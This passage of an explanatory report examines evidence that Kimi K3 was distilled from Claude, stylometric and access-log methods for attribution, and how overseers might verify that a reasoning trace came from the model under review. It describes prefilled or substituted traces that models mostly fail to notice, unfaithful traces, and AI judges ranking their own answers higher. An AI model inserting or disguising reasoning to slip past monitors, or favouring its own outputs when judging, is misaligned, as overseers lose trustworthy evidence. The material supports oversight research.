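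The detectors' reasons help to separate the two. When the detectors attributed an open model's text to Claude, they usually cited few of the traits that distinguish Claude from other labs' models, which suggests they were guessing. K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors noted the same dry wit in those models' texts as in Claude's. Opus 5.5 also noted closing quotations and endings that return to the opening, while Argon noted spaced dashes and asides in brackets.

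Attributing a text to Claude evidently isn't enough to make a detector cite Claude's traits. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude, nearly as many as K3's, but cited far fewer of Claude's traits in K2's texts than in K3's. Similarly, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 found several of GPT's traits and almost none of Claude's in the texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's two newest models.

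### A check with Burrows' Delta

Burrows' Delta is a more independent check because it compares only rates, so a lab's fame doesn't affect the result. Desai and colleagues used the same version that had separated the three big labs. They compared each pair of models on the prompts both had answered, separately for stories, news and op-eds.

To find out how small a distance could be, they split each model's texts at random into two halves and measured the distance between the halves, which was about 0.2. The newest Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models and Qwen3.8 Max were between 0.21 and 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, clearly closer than the same labs' earlier models, which were at least 0.27 away. But two full samples answering the same prompts would have a smaller distance than 0.2, because the halves were smaller samples and answered different prompts, so these results don't mean that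 K3 is almost identical to Claude.

The closer Delta placed a model to Claude relative to GPT, the more of its texts the detectors tended to attribute to Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). For example, MiniMax's M2.5 was nearest to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the detectors mostly chose Claude. Its successor, M3, was nearest to GPT-5.6 Sol on news and op-eds, and the detectors nearly always chose GPT. If the detectors had only been defaulting to familiar names, there would be no reason to expect their guesses to match the word counts so closely.

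K3 could still resemble Claude because both are recent and the whole field is converging. Earlier research by Clark and colleagues found that recent models from several labs share a dense style, which saves tokens but is harder for people to read. Desai and colleagues tested whether this shared style explains the resemblance. They measured density in six ways, including strings of three or more nouns ("customer data retention policy"), the distance between grammatically linked words, and unusual word pairs. They then used regression to predict each Delta feature from these measures, subtracted the predictions, and recalculated all the distances from what was left.

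Suppose, for example, that an older Kimi model used "the" 60 times per thousand words, K3 uses it 50 times and Claude uses it 48 times. If we would expect K3's greater density alone to lower the rate to 55, then density accounts for half of the drop, and only the other half counts as a move towards Claude.

After this correction, K3 and GLM-5.3 were still nearest to a Claude model in all three kinds of text, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still nearest to a GPT model. The moves towards GPT did not shrink, but K3's move towards Claude shrank to 48% of its original size and GLM-5.3's to 71%. Five of the 12 measured moves towards Claude were no longer statistically significant. About half of K3's move towards Claude may therefore reflect a style that many recent models share. The correction could also remove too much, because if K3 had learned to write densely by training on Claude's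 answers, the regression would subtract that effect too.

All of these tests used finished prose. In August 2026, researchers also compared K3's reasoning with that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 90 questions. One of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack that there was "no proof" of distillation, though the results were consistent with it.

### How a student picks up its teacher's grammar

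Style can be evidence of copying only if a student model inherits its teacher's habits. The experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that it does, since two different base models became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an investigator can identify a student's teacher from the student's texts, which is closer to the question about K3.

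The researchers used GPT-2 as the student and five larger open models as teachers: two sizes of Llama 3, two models by Mistral and one by Google. For each of seven tasks, they trained students on each teacher's answers. They therefore knew each student's teacher, but nobody outside Moonshot has that information about K3.

The obvious ways to identify a student's teacher failed. One was to measure how similar the student's texts were to each teacher's. On one set of science questions, texts by a student of the smaller Llama model were more similar to the larger Llama's (0.71) than to the smaller one's (0.65). Another was to measure how predictable the student's text was to each teacher, on the assumption that it would be most predictable to the student's own teacher. But summaries by the student of Google's model were much less predictable to that model than expected.

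Grammatical patterns worked better. Software can label each word in a text with its part of speech, so that "a tense and moving" and "the slow but rewarding" both become determiner, adjective, conjunction, adjective. Wadhwa and colleagues found the 50 four-word patterns that the teachers used most, trained a logistic regression to tell the teachers apart by which patterns appeared in a text, and then applied it to the students' texts. The table shows how often it identified the right teacher, in percent, compared with classifiers that used sequences of one to four words or the neural network BERT. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

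| Task | Grammar patterns | Word sequences | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical papers | 71 | 68 | 55 |
| Everyday-knowledge questions | 69 | 56 | 44 |
| Summaries of news articles | 60 | 58 | 46 |
| Questions about cause and effect | 59 | 50 | 35 |
| General instructions | 55 | 56 | 51 |
| Summaries of film reviews | 54 | 44 | 40 |
| Science questions | 51 | 48 | 38 |

A student model learns by predicting its teacher's text one token at a time. If the teacher often puts two adjectives before a noun, that pattern appears in thousands of examples on every subject, and each one makes the student more likely to produce it. Any particular pair of adjectives is much rarer and depends on the subject. This is probably why grammar carries over better than wording, although grammar's advantage was only two or three points on three of the seven tasks, and there was none on general instructions.

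These results support the idea that style passes from teacher to student, even when the amount of text is modest. For the general instructions, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled only 10,000 examples. But K3's case is harder. Each student in the study had one teacher and no later training, whereas a commercial model learns from many sources and goes through several more rounds of tuning, which could blur the pattern. The true teacher was also always among the five candidates, so the classifier had no option for "no teacher", and the main question for K3 is whether it had a teacher at all.

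A student model may also inherit only part of its teacher's style. In the tests by Modarres and colleagues, classifiers could tell students from their teachers at least three-quarters of the time, so a model that doesn't sound like Claude may still have learned from it.

### Other ways to end up sounding like Claude

K3 could resemble Claude because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, or for other reasons. Each explanation leads to a prediction that the tests can at least partly check.

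| Explanation | What it predicts | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| The detectors fall back on familiar labs | Word counts do not place K3 near Claude | They do |
| Recent models converge on a dense style | K3 no longer stands out as close to Claude once density is removed | It is still nearest to Claude, but half of the move has gone |
| The web is full of AI text | Labs drift gradually, all towards the most widely used models | Moonshot and Zhipu moved towards Claude, Alibaba and MiniMax towards GPT |
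| Labs buy data from the same suppliers | A sudden move towards one lab, perhaps by several customers at once | Consistent with K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| The lab distils the model directly | A sudden move towards one lab, after heavy use of its models | Consistent with K3 and GLM-5.3 |

Web text is a weak explanation for the difference between the labs, because they can all collect much the same pages. But labs filter those pages differently, so it can't be ruled out. For example, a company that wanted good programming data might choose pages with an unusual amount of text by Claude, and its model could pick up Claude's style even if the company never sent Claude a question.

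It is harder to rule out that the lab bought the transcripts from a supplier. Anthropic says that some resellers of Claude access save their customers' conversations and sell them, and that another Chinese company, SenseTime, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors. A model trained on bought transcripts would sound just like one trained on transcripts the lab collected itself. But a lab that ran thousands of fraudulent accounts would bear a very different responsibility from one that bought a dataset whose origin the seller may have hidden.

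A model might pick up Claude's style without copying any of its sentences. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude to score and filter its training data. If Claude gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, a model trained on the text it scores highly will pick up some of Claude's style, and a search for copied text would find nothing.

The style evidence therefore makes it likely that Claude's output or judgments influenced K3 in some way, but it reveals much less about how. It also can't settle Kratsios's claim about Fable 5. The comparison included Sonnet 4.6 and three Claude models released after K3, but not Fable 5 or any earlier Opus model, so nobody has tested whether K3 is closer to Fable 5 or to an earlier Opus. Even that test might not settle the claim, because the detectors rarely identify the right version of a recent model. Related models are also easily confused, as with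 the student that looked more like the larger Llama than like its real teacher.

### Comparing style with the reported campaigns

A method for detecting distillation should identify the right teacher when there is other evidence of copying. Anthropic has published counts for the distillation campaigns it attributes to each lab, so it is possible to check whether the labs that used Claude most are the ones whose models now sound like it.

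| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Next model in the test | Closest style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B (August) | GPT |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | Kimi K3 (July) | Claude |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported in February 2026 | M2.5 (February) | Claude |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | GLM-5.3 (August) | Claude |

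(For Qwen3.8 27B, the last column gives the detectors' most common answer.)

Three of the four match, but the exception, Alibaba's, is by far the largest campaign. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's output for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's claims, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The style test included only one of these models, Qwen3.6 27B, and Fable 5.2 attributed 89% of its texts to Alibaba. If Anthropic is right, a lab can train a model on a great deal of Claude's output and the best detector can still attribute the model's texts to that lab.

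The kind of data may explain this. Anthropic says that Alibaba concentrated on reasoning, software engineering and long tasks for agents, whereas Desai and colleagues tested stories, news and op-eds. Moonshot allegedly saved some of the customer conversations it forwarded to Claude, which would have included more everyday writing. Testing the models' code and technical explanations for signs of Claude would be a good way to check this guess.

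The three matches are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the official claims cover so many models. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so a resemblance between K3 and any of the four would have been "consistent with reported distillation". The reports on Alibaba name both Claude and GPT, so a resemblance to either would have fit. The advisory makes a more specific claim about the older Kimi K2, that Moonshot trained it on data from GPT-4o. Yet Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed most of K2's texts to Claude. The detectors were probably guessing, since they cited few of Claude's traits, but the mismatch shows that an attribution alone is poor evidence of whose outputs a model was trained on.

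MiniMax is another imperfect match. The advisory's paragraph on MiniMax's M2 model names only Claude and Gemini models as sources, though Desai and colleagues cite the advisory as linking MiniMax to GPT-5. Such a link would explain why MiniMax's newer models sound like GPT. Anthropic gives a better reason to suspect that GPT was a source. It says MiniMax secretly set up a company that resells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the conversations.

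A fairer test would fix the prediction before anyone looked at the style. Researchers could take new models from labs that nobody suspects of copying, along with models whose developers openly used a particular teacher, and measure how often the method finds a teacher where there was none or names the wrong one. Until then, the method has no known false positive rate for distillation, even if detectors are accurate at identifying the big labs' own texts.

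### What access records can show

Anthropic's case doesn't depend on K3's writing style. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, from February 2026, says Anthropic traced MiniMax's campaign through data about the requests and the computers that sent them, then compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's published plans. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

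Style could not have revealed any of this. Records like these can identify the version of Claude, the dates, the number of exchanges and the kind of task, and they exist before there is a new model to examine. They could also settle the disagreement about Fable, because Anthropic's server records would show whether Moonshot's accounts sent many requests to Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12 or in early July. Anthropic's count of 23 million exchanges is not detailed enough to settle it, because it covers May to July as a whole, including two weeks after K3's release.

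Anthropic's records also have gaps. It is difficult to attribute requests to a company when everyone uses the same resellers, and Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If a lab bought its transcripts from a vendor, Anthropic's records would show only the original customers' requests. The lab's model might still sound like Claude, so its style could raise suspicion of copying even when the records did not show it.

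A lab might also send Claude millions of questions without training on the answers, for example to compare Claude with its own model or to get programming work done. Anthropic says that Moonshot built a system to turn saved exchanges into training data, but this claim too rests on unpublished records. A watermark in Claude's answers could link them to a student model more directly, but Wadhwa and colleagues note that this works only if the student's training data carried the watermark.

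The most direct evidence would be K3's training data. An auditor with access to that data and to Anthropic's server records could search the data for answers Claude had given. Long exact matches would show that Moonshot had trained on Claude's output, and the server records would show whether Fable or Opus wrote it and whether Moonshot's own accounts had requested it.

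## Matching a reasoning trace to the model that shows it

The style tests on Kimi K3 used finished prose. Overseers also need to know whether a reasoning trace came from the model under review, another model, an editor or a summariser.

### What a displayed trace may be

Some services show a model's raw reasoning, the tokens it generated before its answer. DeepSeek's developer documentation page *Thinking Mode* explains that the company's service returns the chain of thought itself in a separate field from the answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also read its raw reasoning.

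Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the raw text. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, which Claude never sees. Newer models, such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, show the summary only if the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes Gemini's displayed thoughts as summarised versions of the raw ones.

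Readers can easily mistake a summary of a model's reasoning for the original, because it may sound like somebody thinking aloud. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary has a bold title and includes the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, and then the model answers in one plain sentence. A reader can't tell which of the summary's words, if any, the model used in its reasoning.

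Someone other than the model may also have written part of a trace. One way to do this is prefill, which is text placed in the model's own turn for the model to continue. Anyone running an open-weight model can start its reasoning with any sentence they like. On Anthropic's own service, Claude 4.6 and later models reject a prefilled turn, and earlier ones reject it when thinking is on. But anyone can still edit a saved copy of a transcript.

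Anthropic has a better check than style for reasoning sent to its own service. Each block of Claude's thinking carries a signature, which contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When a developer sends the block back in a later request, the server uses the signature to verify that Claude generated it. Google also attaches an encrypted signature to each of Gemini's thoughts. OpenAI's service discards reasoning that came from another model family and, from GPT-6.2 onwards, reasoning that follows an edited passage of the conversation. OpenAI describes this as a safeguard against distillation.

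These signatures are of little use to an outside overseer. Only the provider can decrypt them, and for several of the newest Claude models, Anthropic's server accepts blocks only from the account that produced them or a linked account. Someone who receives a transcript from another company may therefore have only the text to examine.

Even if a model wrote every word of a trace, it may have learned its way of reasoning from another model through distillation. The trace is then its own, but a style test may point to the teacher or to another of the teacher's students.

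### How models' traces differ

Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, looked for the basic operations that reasoning traces have in common, then tested whether a model's use of them identifies it. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 models in six families, on eight sets of test problems in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. Their method relies on how sentences begin:

1. Take the first three words of every sentence. Keep an opening only if it occurs in at least 100 traces and at least three of the problem sets, and if all its words are among the 2,000 most common. This left 5,464 openings.
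2. Convert each opening to an embedding and let a program group the similar ones. Lee and colleagues tried six to eleven groups and chose seven, because a language model's own sorting agreed best with that number.
3. Divide each trace into spans. A new span starts wherever a sentence begins with one of the openings, and takes its label from that opening's group.

| Operation | Typical openings | What the model is doing |
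|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" | Starting a new step |
| Grounding | "the question is", "looking at" | Stating facts or given information |
| Constraining | "we need to", "now we need" | Working out what a solution requires |
| Inferring | "so the answer" | Drawing a conclusion |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "for example if" | Trying out a possibility |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" | Raising a complication |
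| Backtracking | "wait no", "wait let me" | Suspecting an error |

The limit to common words removes openings such as "the double bond", which show that the problem is about chemistry but do little to identify the model. Mosteller and Wallace preferred function words for the same reason.

All 12 models used all seven operations, but in different proportions. Moonshot's Kimi models did a lot of constraining, while the two Claude models and Grok-3-Mini did a lot of grounding. To identify the model, Lee and colleagues calculated 117 measures from each trace's sequence of operations, such as how often each operation occurs, which quarter of the trace it occurs in, and which operation tends to follow it. They added counts of up to 8,000 words from the phrases that open the spans, and trained a classifier made of many small decision trees.

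The classifier identified the right model for 79.9% of traces on problems absent from its training, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The average area under the curve was 98.7%. Traces from different models evidently differ strongly in style. However, the classifier used the opening words as well as the operations, so this result doesn't show how well the pattern of operations alone could identify a model. The test problems also came from the same eight collections as the training problems, so it's unclear how well the method works on a new kind of task.

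Most of the errors were between closely related models. The classifier attributed 41% of R1-Distill-Llama-70B's traces to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and 29% of the Qwen model's traces to the Llama one. DeepSeek made these two small models from different base models, Llama and Qwen, but trained both on the reasoning of its large model R1. Sun and colleagues saw the same effect in ordinary answers. A trace that matches one model may therefore have come from another model trained on the same large model's reasoning.

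The classifier also confused Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with each other in 21% to 26% of cases, possibly because of how Anthropic displays reasoning. Lee and colleagues describe all their traces as raw, but according to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, an older version of its guide, a different model summarised the thinking of Claude 4 models. Customers had to contact the sales team to get the full text, and Lee and colleagues don't mention doing so. Some or all of their Claude traces were therefore probably summaries. If the same model summarised the thinking of both, part of the style that appears to be Claude's is the summariser's.

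### Tracing each sentence to a teacher or a student

When a student model has learned to reason from a teacher, some sentences in its traces may owe more to the teacher than others. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to sort them by comparing three models: the teacher, the original student (before training on the teacher's reasoning) and the distilled student (after it). The distilled student solves a problem, and the method then computes the probability that each model would have written each sentence of the trace, given the text before it.

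Long sentences would always look improbable if one simply multiplied the probabilities of their tokens, so Liu and colleagues use the geometric mean. For a sentence of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

p(sentence) = exp( (1/n) · Σ log pₖ )

For example, if a sentence has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the sentence's score is the cube root of that, 0.71.

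Two thresholds, α and β, then decide the label, in this order:

1. If all three probabilities are within α of each other, the sentence is *shared*. Both models would have written it anyway.
2. If the teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than β, it is a *teacher* sentence.
3. If the original student's exceeds the teacher's by more than β, it is a *student* sentence.
4. Otherwise it is *boosted*. The teacher and the original student found it about equally likely, but training changed its probability, usually upwards.

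In this invented example, α is 0.1 and β is 0.15.

| Teacher | Original student | Distilled student | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 | Shared |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.85 | Teacher |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.78 | Student |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.85 | Boosted |

The thresholds involve some judgment. Ten people looked at charts of the probabilities and picked out the differences they considered negligible, which gave an α of 0.1. Liu and colleagues chose β separately for each model and test, between 0.1 and 0.2, so that the labels overlapped as little as possible. In the one case where they show results for several values of β, the main trends stayed the same.

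In tests on three open models, using competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the traces on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the distilled students analysed the question and planned their work. In the two smaller models (7 and 8 billion parameters), teacher sentences were more common in correct answers and boosted sentences in wrong ones. Training on a teacher's reasoning can therefore strengthen habits the student already had, including unhelpful ones.

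In the 7-billion-parameter model, nearly all sentences after about 4,000 tokens were labeled as the teacher's. Its original student could handle only about that much text, so it probably gave low probabilities to almost anything later. Those sentences may have been labeled as the teacher's only because the trace had become too long for the original student.

Still, the labels seem to capture something real, because they helped in choosing training data. From several teacher answers to each question, Liu and colleagues chose the one with the most teacher sentences and trained new students on it. These students' average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points higher than that of students trained on randomly chosen answers.

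The method can also help identify an unknown teacher. Liu and colleagues trained a student on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and analysed it twice, once with R1 as the supposed teacher and once with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. With gpt-oss-120b, the wrong teacher, teacher sentences were the rarest kind and student sentences were relatively common. The researchers conclude that the method can identify the true teacher "to some extent". That is reasonable for a test in which one of the two candidates was right, but one candidate would still have fitted better if neither had been the real teacher.

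The distilled student generated every sentence in the trace, including those that Liu and colleagues attribute to the teacher. The labels describe where the student's habits came from. An overseer who found many sentences labeled as the teacher's would learn about the model's training but would have no reason to think that anyone had tampered with the trace.

Few overseers could run this analysis on a commercial model. It requires the raw trace and the probabilities that all three models assign to its exact words, and the developer may never have released the original student. A style check requires only the text of some traces.

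### How a style check on traces could work

An overseer who has a trace and wants to know whether a particular model wrote it faces a verification problem, and could adapt the impostors method. In outline:

1. Run the named model on the same problem perhaps 20 times, with the same instructions, tools and effort setting. These are the reference traces.
2. Run other models on the same problem to get impostor traces. Include the hardest rivals, such as the model's siblings, its likely teacher and other students of that teacher.
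3. Count features that depend little on the problem, such as function words, punctuation and the sentence openings from ReasonOps.
4. Run the random rounds of the impostors method, checking each time whether the questioned trace is closer to a reference trace than to every impostor.
5. Set the thresholds for a match and a mismatch in advance, using other problems and traces of known origin.

Using the same problem matters because the operations vary with the task. Lee and colleagues found, for example, that constraining was more common in programming problems and hypothesizing was more common in difficult multiple-choice questions. If the reference traces came from programming and the questioned one from chemistry, a genuine trace could easily look like another model's.

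An overseer would need to test around 300 traces from other models, with no false matches, to show that fewer than about 1% of such traces pass as the named model's. Some of the traces should come from models that weren't used to choose the features or thresholds, because the real source may be a model the overseer has never tested.

Neither ReasonOps nor the work by Liu and colleagues tests this design. The ReasonOps classifier always picks one of 12 models, so its 79.9% accuracy is weak evidence of how often a trace from any other model would pass. The result suggests that sentence openings are good features to try.

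An inserted passage would be harder to catch than a trace taken entirely from elsewhere. If someone adds one paragraph to a long trace, the rest still resembles the named model's writing, so the total score barely changes. The overseer could score each part of the trace separately, but Modarres and colleagues found that short texts give weak evidence.

### Why summaries and effort settings break the check

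A summary replaces most of the wording that the check measures. If the overseer compares a summary with raw reference traces, a genuine trace will seem not to match, because a different model wrote the summary. Comparing summaries with summaries avoids that error but creates a worse one. If the provider replaced the reasoning model and kept the summariser, the style of the summaries might barely change, and the check would wrongly report a match.

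What a summary covers may provide some evidence about the original model, since the classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on summaries identified the right source more than half the time. But it was wrong far too often to verify a single trace. A provider can also change its summariser without changing the model, which would make every new trace look suspicious.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. A model that thinks for longer has more room to check its work and reconsider, so its mixture of operations probably changes. Suppose a model begins 12% of its spans with a phrase like "wait no" at high effort but only 3% at low effort, while a rival does so in 4% of its spans. On this feature, the model's low-effort traces are more like the rival's than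 like its own high-effort traces. Lee and colleagues did not compare effort levels, so it is unknown how much this affects their classifier.

An overseer could fix this by collecting reference traces at the same effort setting, but may not know what it was. OpenAI lets developers change the effort partway through a conversation, and the response still lists the original level. The amount of reasoning also varies within a setting, because both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models adjust it to the problem. A cautious overseer would collect reference traces at every available level and accept a match with any of them, although this also makes a trace from another model more likely to be accepted.

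### A model's own trace may not explain its answer

Whether a trace is faithful to the computation behind the answer is a separate question from which model wrote it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) shows this with experiments on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated arithmetic word problems. In one problem, the model has to work out the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees living there and the number of organs each manatee has. Because the problems are computer-generated, the quantities needed at each step are known, and a program can check every line of a model's trace.

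They trained small models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters. In one experiment they swapped the traces in the training data between unrelated problems. For example, the manatee problem might be followed by the trace from another problem and then by its own correct answer. After this training, the model still correctly answered 82% of new problems that were no longer than those in training. Before each answer it wrote a trace that belonged to some other problem, and none of its traces passed the check.

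The model generated all of this text itself, so a perfect test of provenance would report a match every time. But the trace cannot explain the answer, because the two are about different quantities. A reader who saw only the trace and the score might have assumed that the trace led to the answer.

Easy problems raise the 82% average. The model solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. On problems longer than any in training, it did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would be right about 15% of the time. Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model to answer without writing any trace, and it scored 87.6%. The swapped traces therefore seem to have been useless to the model, which solved the short problems without them.

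A trace can also help a model without being readable. In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace into a jumble of word fragments. The model trained on these traces wrote similar jumbles, so none of its traces passed the check either. But it solved 75% of the fifteen-operation problems, while the model that wrote no trace solved 25%.

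The most worrying result for an overseer comes from a model trained normally, on correct traces with no unnecessary steps. On 15-operation problems, the longest in its training, only 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. On 23-operation problems, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). Just over half of those 750 traces had no mistakes in form or arithmetic, so someone who read only the trace would have found nothing wrong. Their errors, usually a step that used the wrong quantity, showed up only when the program compared the trace with the problem.

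Puduppully and colleagues note that they checked whether traces were valid, not whether they were faithful, so an invalid trace might accurately report an error in the model's actual computation. They also warn against applying the percentages to frontier systems, because their own models are tiny. But these models had no incentive to hide anything, which makes the failures harder to dismiss.

Conversely, text that a model did not write can help explain its answer. For example, someone might prefill the model's reasoning with a false premise, and the model might build its answer on that premise. An overseer who discarded the inserted text because its style didn't match the model's would lose the best clue to what went wrong.

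### What a match or a mismatch would tell an overseer

A match would make it unlikely that an unrelated model wrote the whole trace. The overseer could then treat the trace's contents, such as a plan to cheat on a test, as the named model's own output. But text from a sibling model, another student of the same teacher model, or a rewriter trained to imitate the named model might also match. If the traces were summaries, a match might identify only the summariser.

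If a trace contains no plan, a style match would not show that the model had no plan. A style check would give the same result for a faithful trace and for one like the swapped model's. The overseer would need a different kind of test, such as changing a step in the trace to see whether the answer changes.

A mismatch could have several innocent explanations. The provider might have updated the model or its summariser, the developer might have chosen another effort level, or the instructions might have asked for an unusual style. The overseer should therefore first rerun the model under the recorded conditions. If the new traces resemble the questioned one, the reference traces were out of date. If they don't, the overseer has grounds to ask for the signed blocks or the server logs, which can establish where the text came from.

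If foreign traces are rare, most flagged mismatches will be false alarms, as with accusations of AI use. For example, if 10 of 10,000 traces came from somewhere else, and the check flagged 80% of those and 1% of the genuine traces, only about 7% of the flagged traces would be foreign.

If the overseer confirms that another model wrote the traces, a clean record from earlier monitoring means only that the other model's text contained nothing alarming. The overseer then has to judge the model under review by its answers and actions until its own reasoning is available.

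## Whether models recognise their own reasoning

An overseer who doubts that a model wrote a reasoning trace can examine the trace or ask the model. A model normally keeps no record of having written a text, so it has to judge from regularities in the text, much as an outside investigator does. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' cognitive abilities, therefore describes self-recognition as "amnesic authorship attribution".

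### Finished answers

Research on this question began by testing whether models recognise their own finished answers. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models could pick out their own summaries. GPT-4 scored 73.5% without training for the task, according to Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) in *Style, Not Self*, and models that learned to recognise their own text better also came to prefer it more. But Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested ten models and found no consistent ability to recognise their own answers. Given several answers, the models tended to choose the one that seemed best, regardless of which model had written it.

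Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models typically recognised their own text better when choosing between two texts than when judging one alone. They also did better when the texts were in the user's message than in the model's own earlier turns, which is where an inserted trace would be.

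The models in this study also picked whichever text seemed better as their own. They were almost always right against much weaker models and did worse than chance against much stronger ones. Against rivals that people rate equally highly, the fitted accuracy in the two-text test was still above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations, so quality was not the only factor.

When a model tries to recognise its own program code, it may just pick the longer solution. Barkhordar and Thapa found that GPT-5 picked its own solution over Grok's 82% of the time, but always choosing the longer one would have been right 97.5% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84% of the time against DeepSeek, whose code is usually shorter, but only 31.5% against GPT-5, whose code is usually longer. When five models judged single solutions, their balanced accuracy was only 49% to 58%. The code still contained evidence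 of authorship, because a trained classifier could separate most pairs even after the researchers had removed comments and standardised the names and layout.

The evidence that models prefer their own answers is stronger than the evidence that they can recognise them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measures confused bias with quality, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids this by comparing each judge's ranking of an answer with the other judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, even when those answers were among the weakest.

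Recognition can contribute to this bias. St. Amand and colleagues trained a small OpenAI model to recognise its own text. When judging answers, it then ranked its own up to 0.76 places higher on average. When they trained it to identify a Qwen model's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. The effect was weaker in a second model and mostly reversed in a third.

### Edits to a chain of thought

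None of these tests used reasoning traces. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. It used 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA), 200 from a broad academic test (MMLU-Pro) and 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME).

Each model first solved the problems. The researchers then altered half of the traces, put them back in the model's reasoning and told the model that somebody might have modified them. In one version, the model saw a complete trace and gave a verdict. In the other, it saw the first half, finished the reasoning and then gave its verdict. In a separate test, the researchers altered every trace, told the model what kind of change they had made and asked it to find the change.

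| Edit | Did the model notice a change? | Did it find the place? (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one irrelevant sentence | Better than for the other edits | 42.5% to 89.5% |
| Delete one step | Not tested | Under 10% |
| Paraphrase one step | Not tested | Under 10% |
| Delete the second half | Slightly above chance | Not tested |
| Paraphrase the whole passage | Near chance | Not tested |
| Substitute another model's trace | Near chance | Not tested |

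The irrelevant sentence was about the Amazon rainforest, so it stood out in a chemistry or geometry problem. When the researchers instead inserted an on-topic sentence that did not follow from the reasoning, accuracy fell well below chance.

These results rule out a reliable ability but not a weak one. A model has to answer about 57% of 200 questions correctly, or about 68% of 30, before its score differs significantly from guessing.

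Replacing a model's whole reasoning trace with another model's is the most direct test of self-recognition. The models mostly failed it, and the successes that Napa and colleagues describe had little to do with style, since they involved errors that any careful reader could have found. In one case, Qwen noticed that the trace matched the answer options to the wrong letters, probably because the other model had seen them in a different order. In another, the reasoning supported option D but the conclusion named C.

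The models were also no better at spotting edits to their own traces than to other models' traces. On MMLU-Pro, none of the differences was statistically significant. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were using a general ability to notice odd reasoning, not special knowledge of their own reasoning. This fits the results, but the comparison tests whether a model can spot an edit, not whether it can tell which model wrote the trace.

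A few models did use style. Kimi identified one paraphrased step because it lacked the phrase "This means", which all the other steps used. It also detected a missing step because the trace went straight from option G to option I. Such successes were rare. Without a warning, the models made no comment, even when half of the trace was missing or another model had written it.

### Inserted text and stable preferences

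Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) got better results from some closed models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They define prefill awareness as a model's ability to tell text it produced in the current conversation from text that somebody else inserted or changed.

A model might reject inserted text because the text is harmful, without realising that somebody inserted it. The researchers therefore used trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They wrote seven versions of each of 1,527 questions and kept only the questions on which a model gave the same preference all seven times, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

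They then inserted text that argued for one of the two options. It could be the start of the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. They measured two things:

- **Detection:** asked afterwards whether all of its text was its own or somebody had inserted some of it, the model answers "not me".
- **Resistance:** the model abandons the position in the inserted text, whether or not it comments on it.

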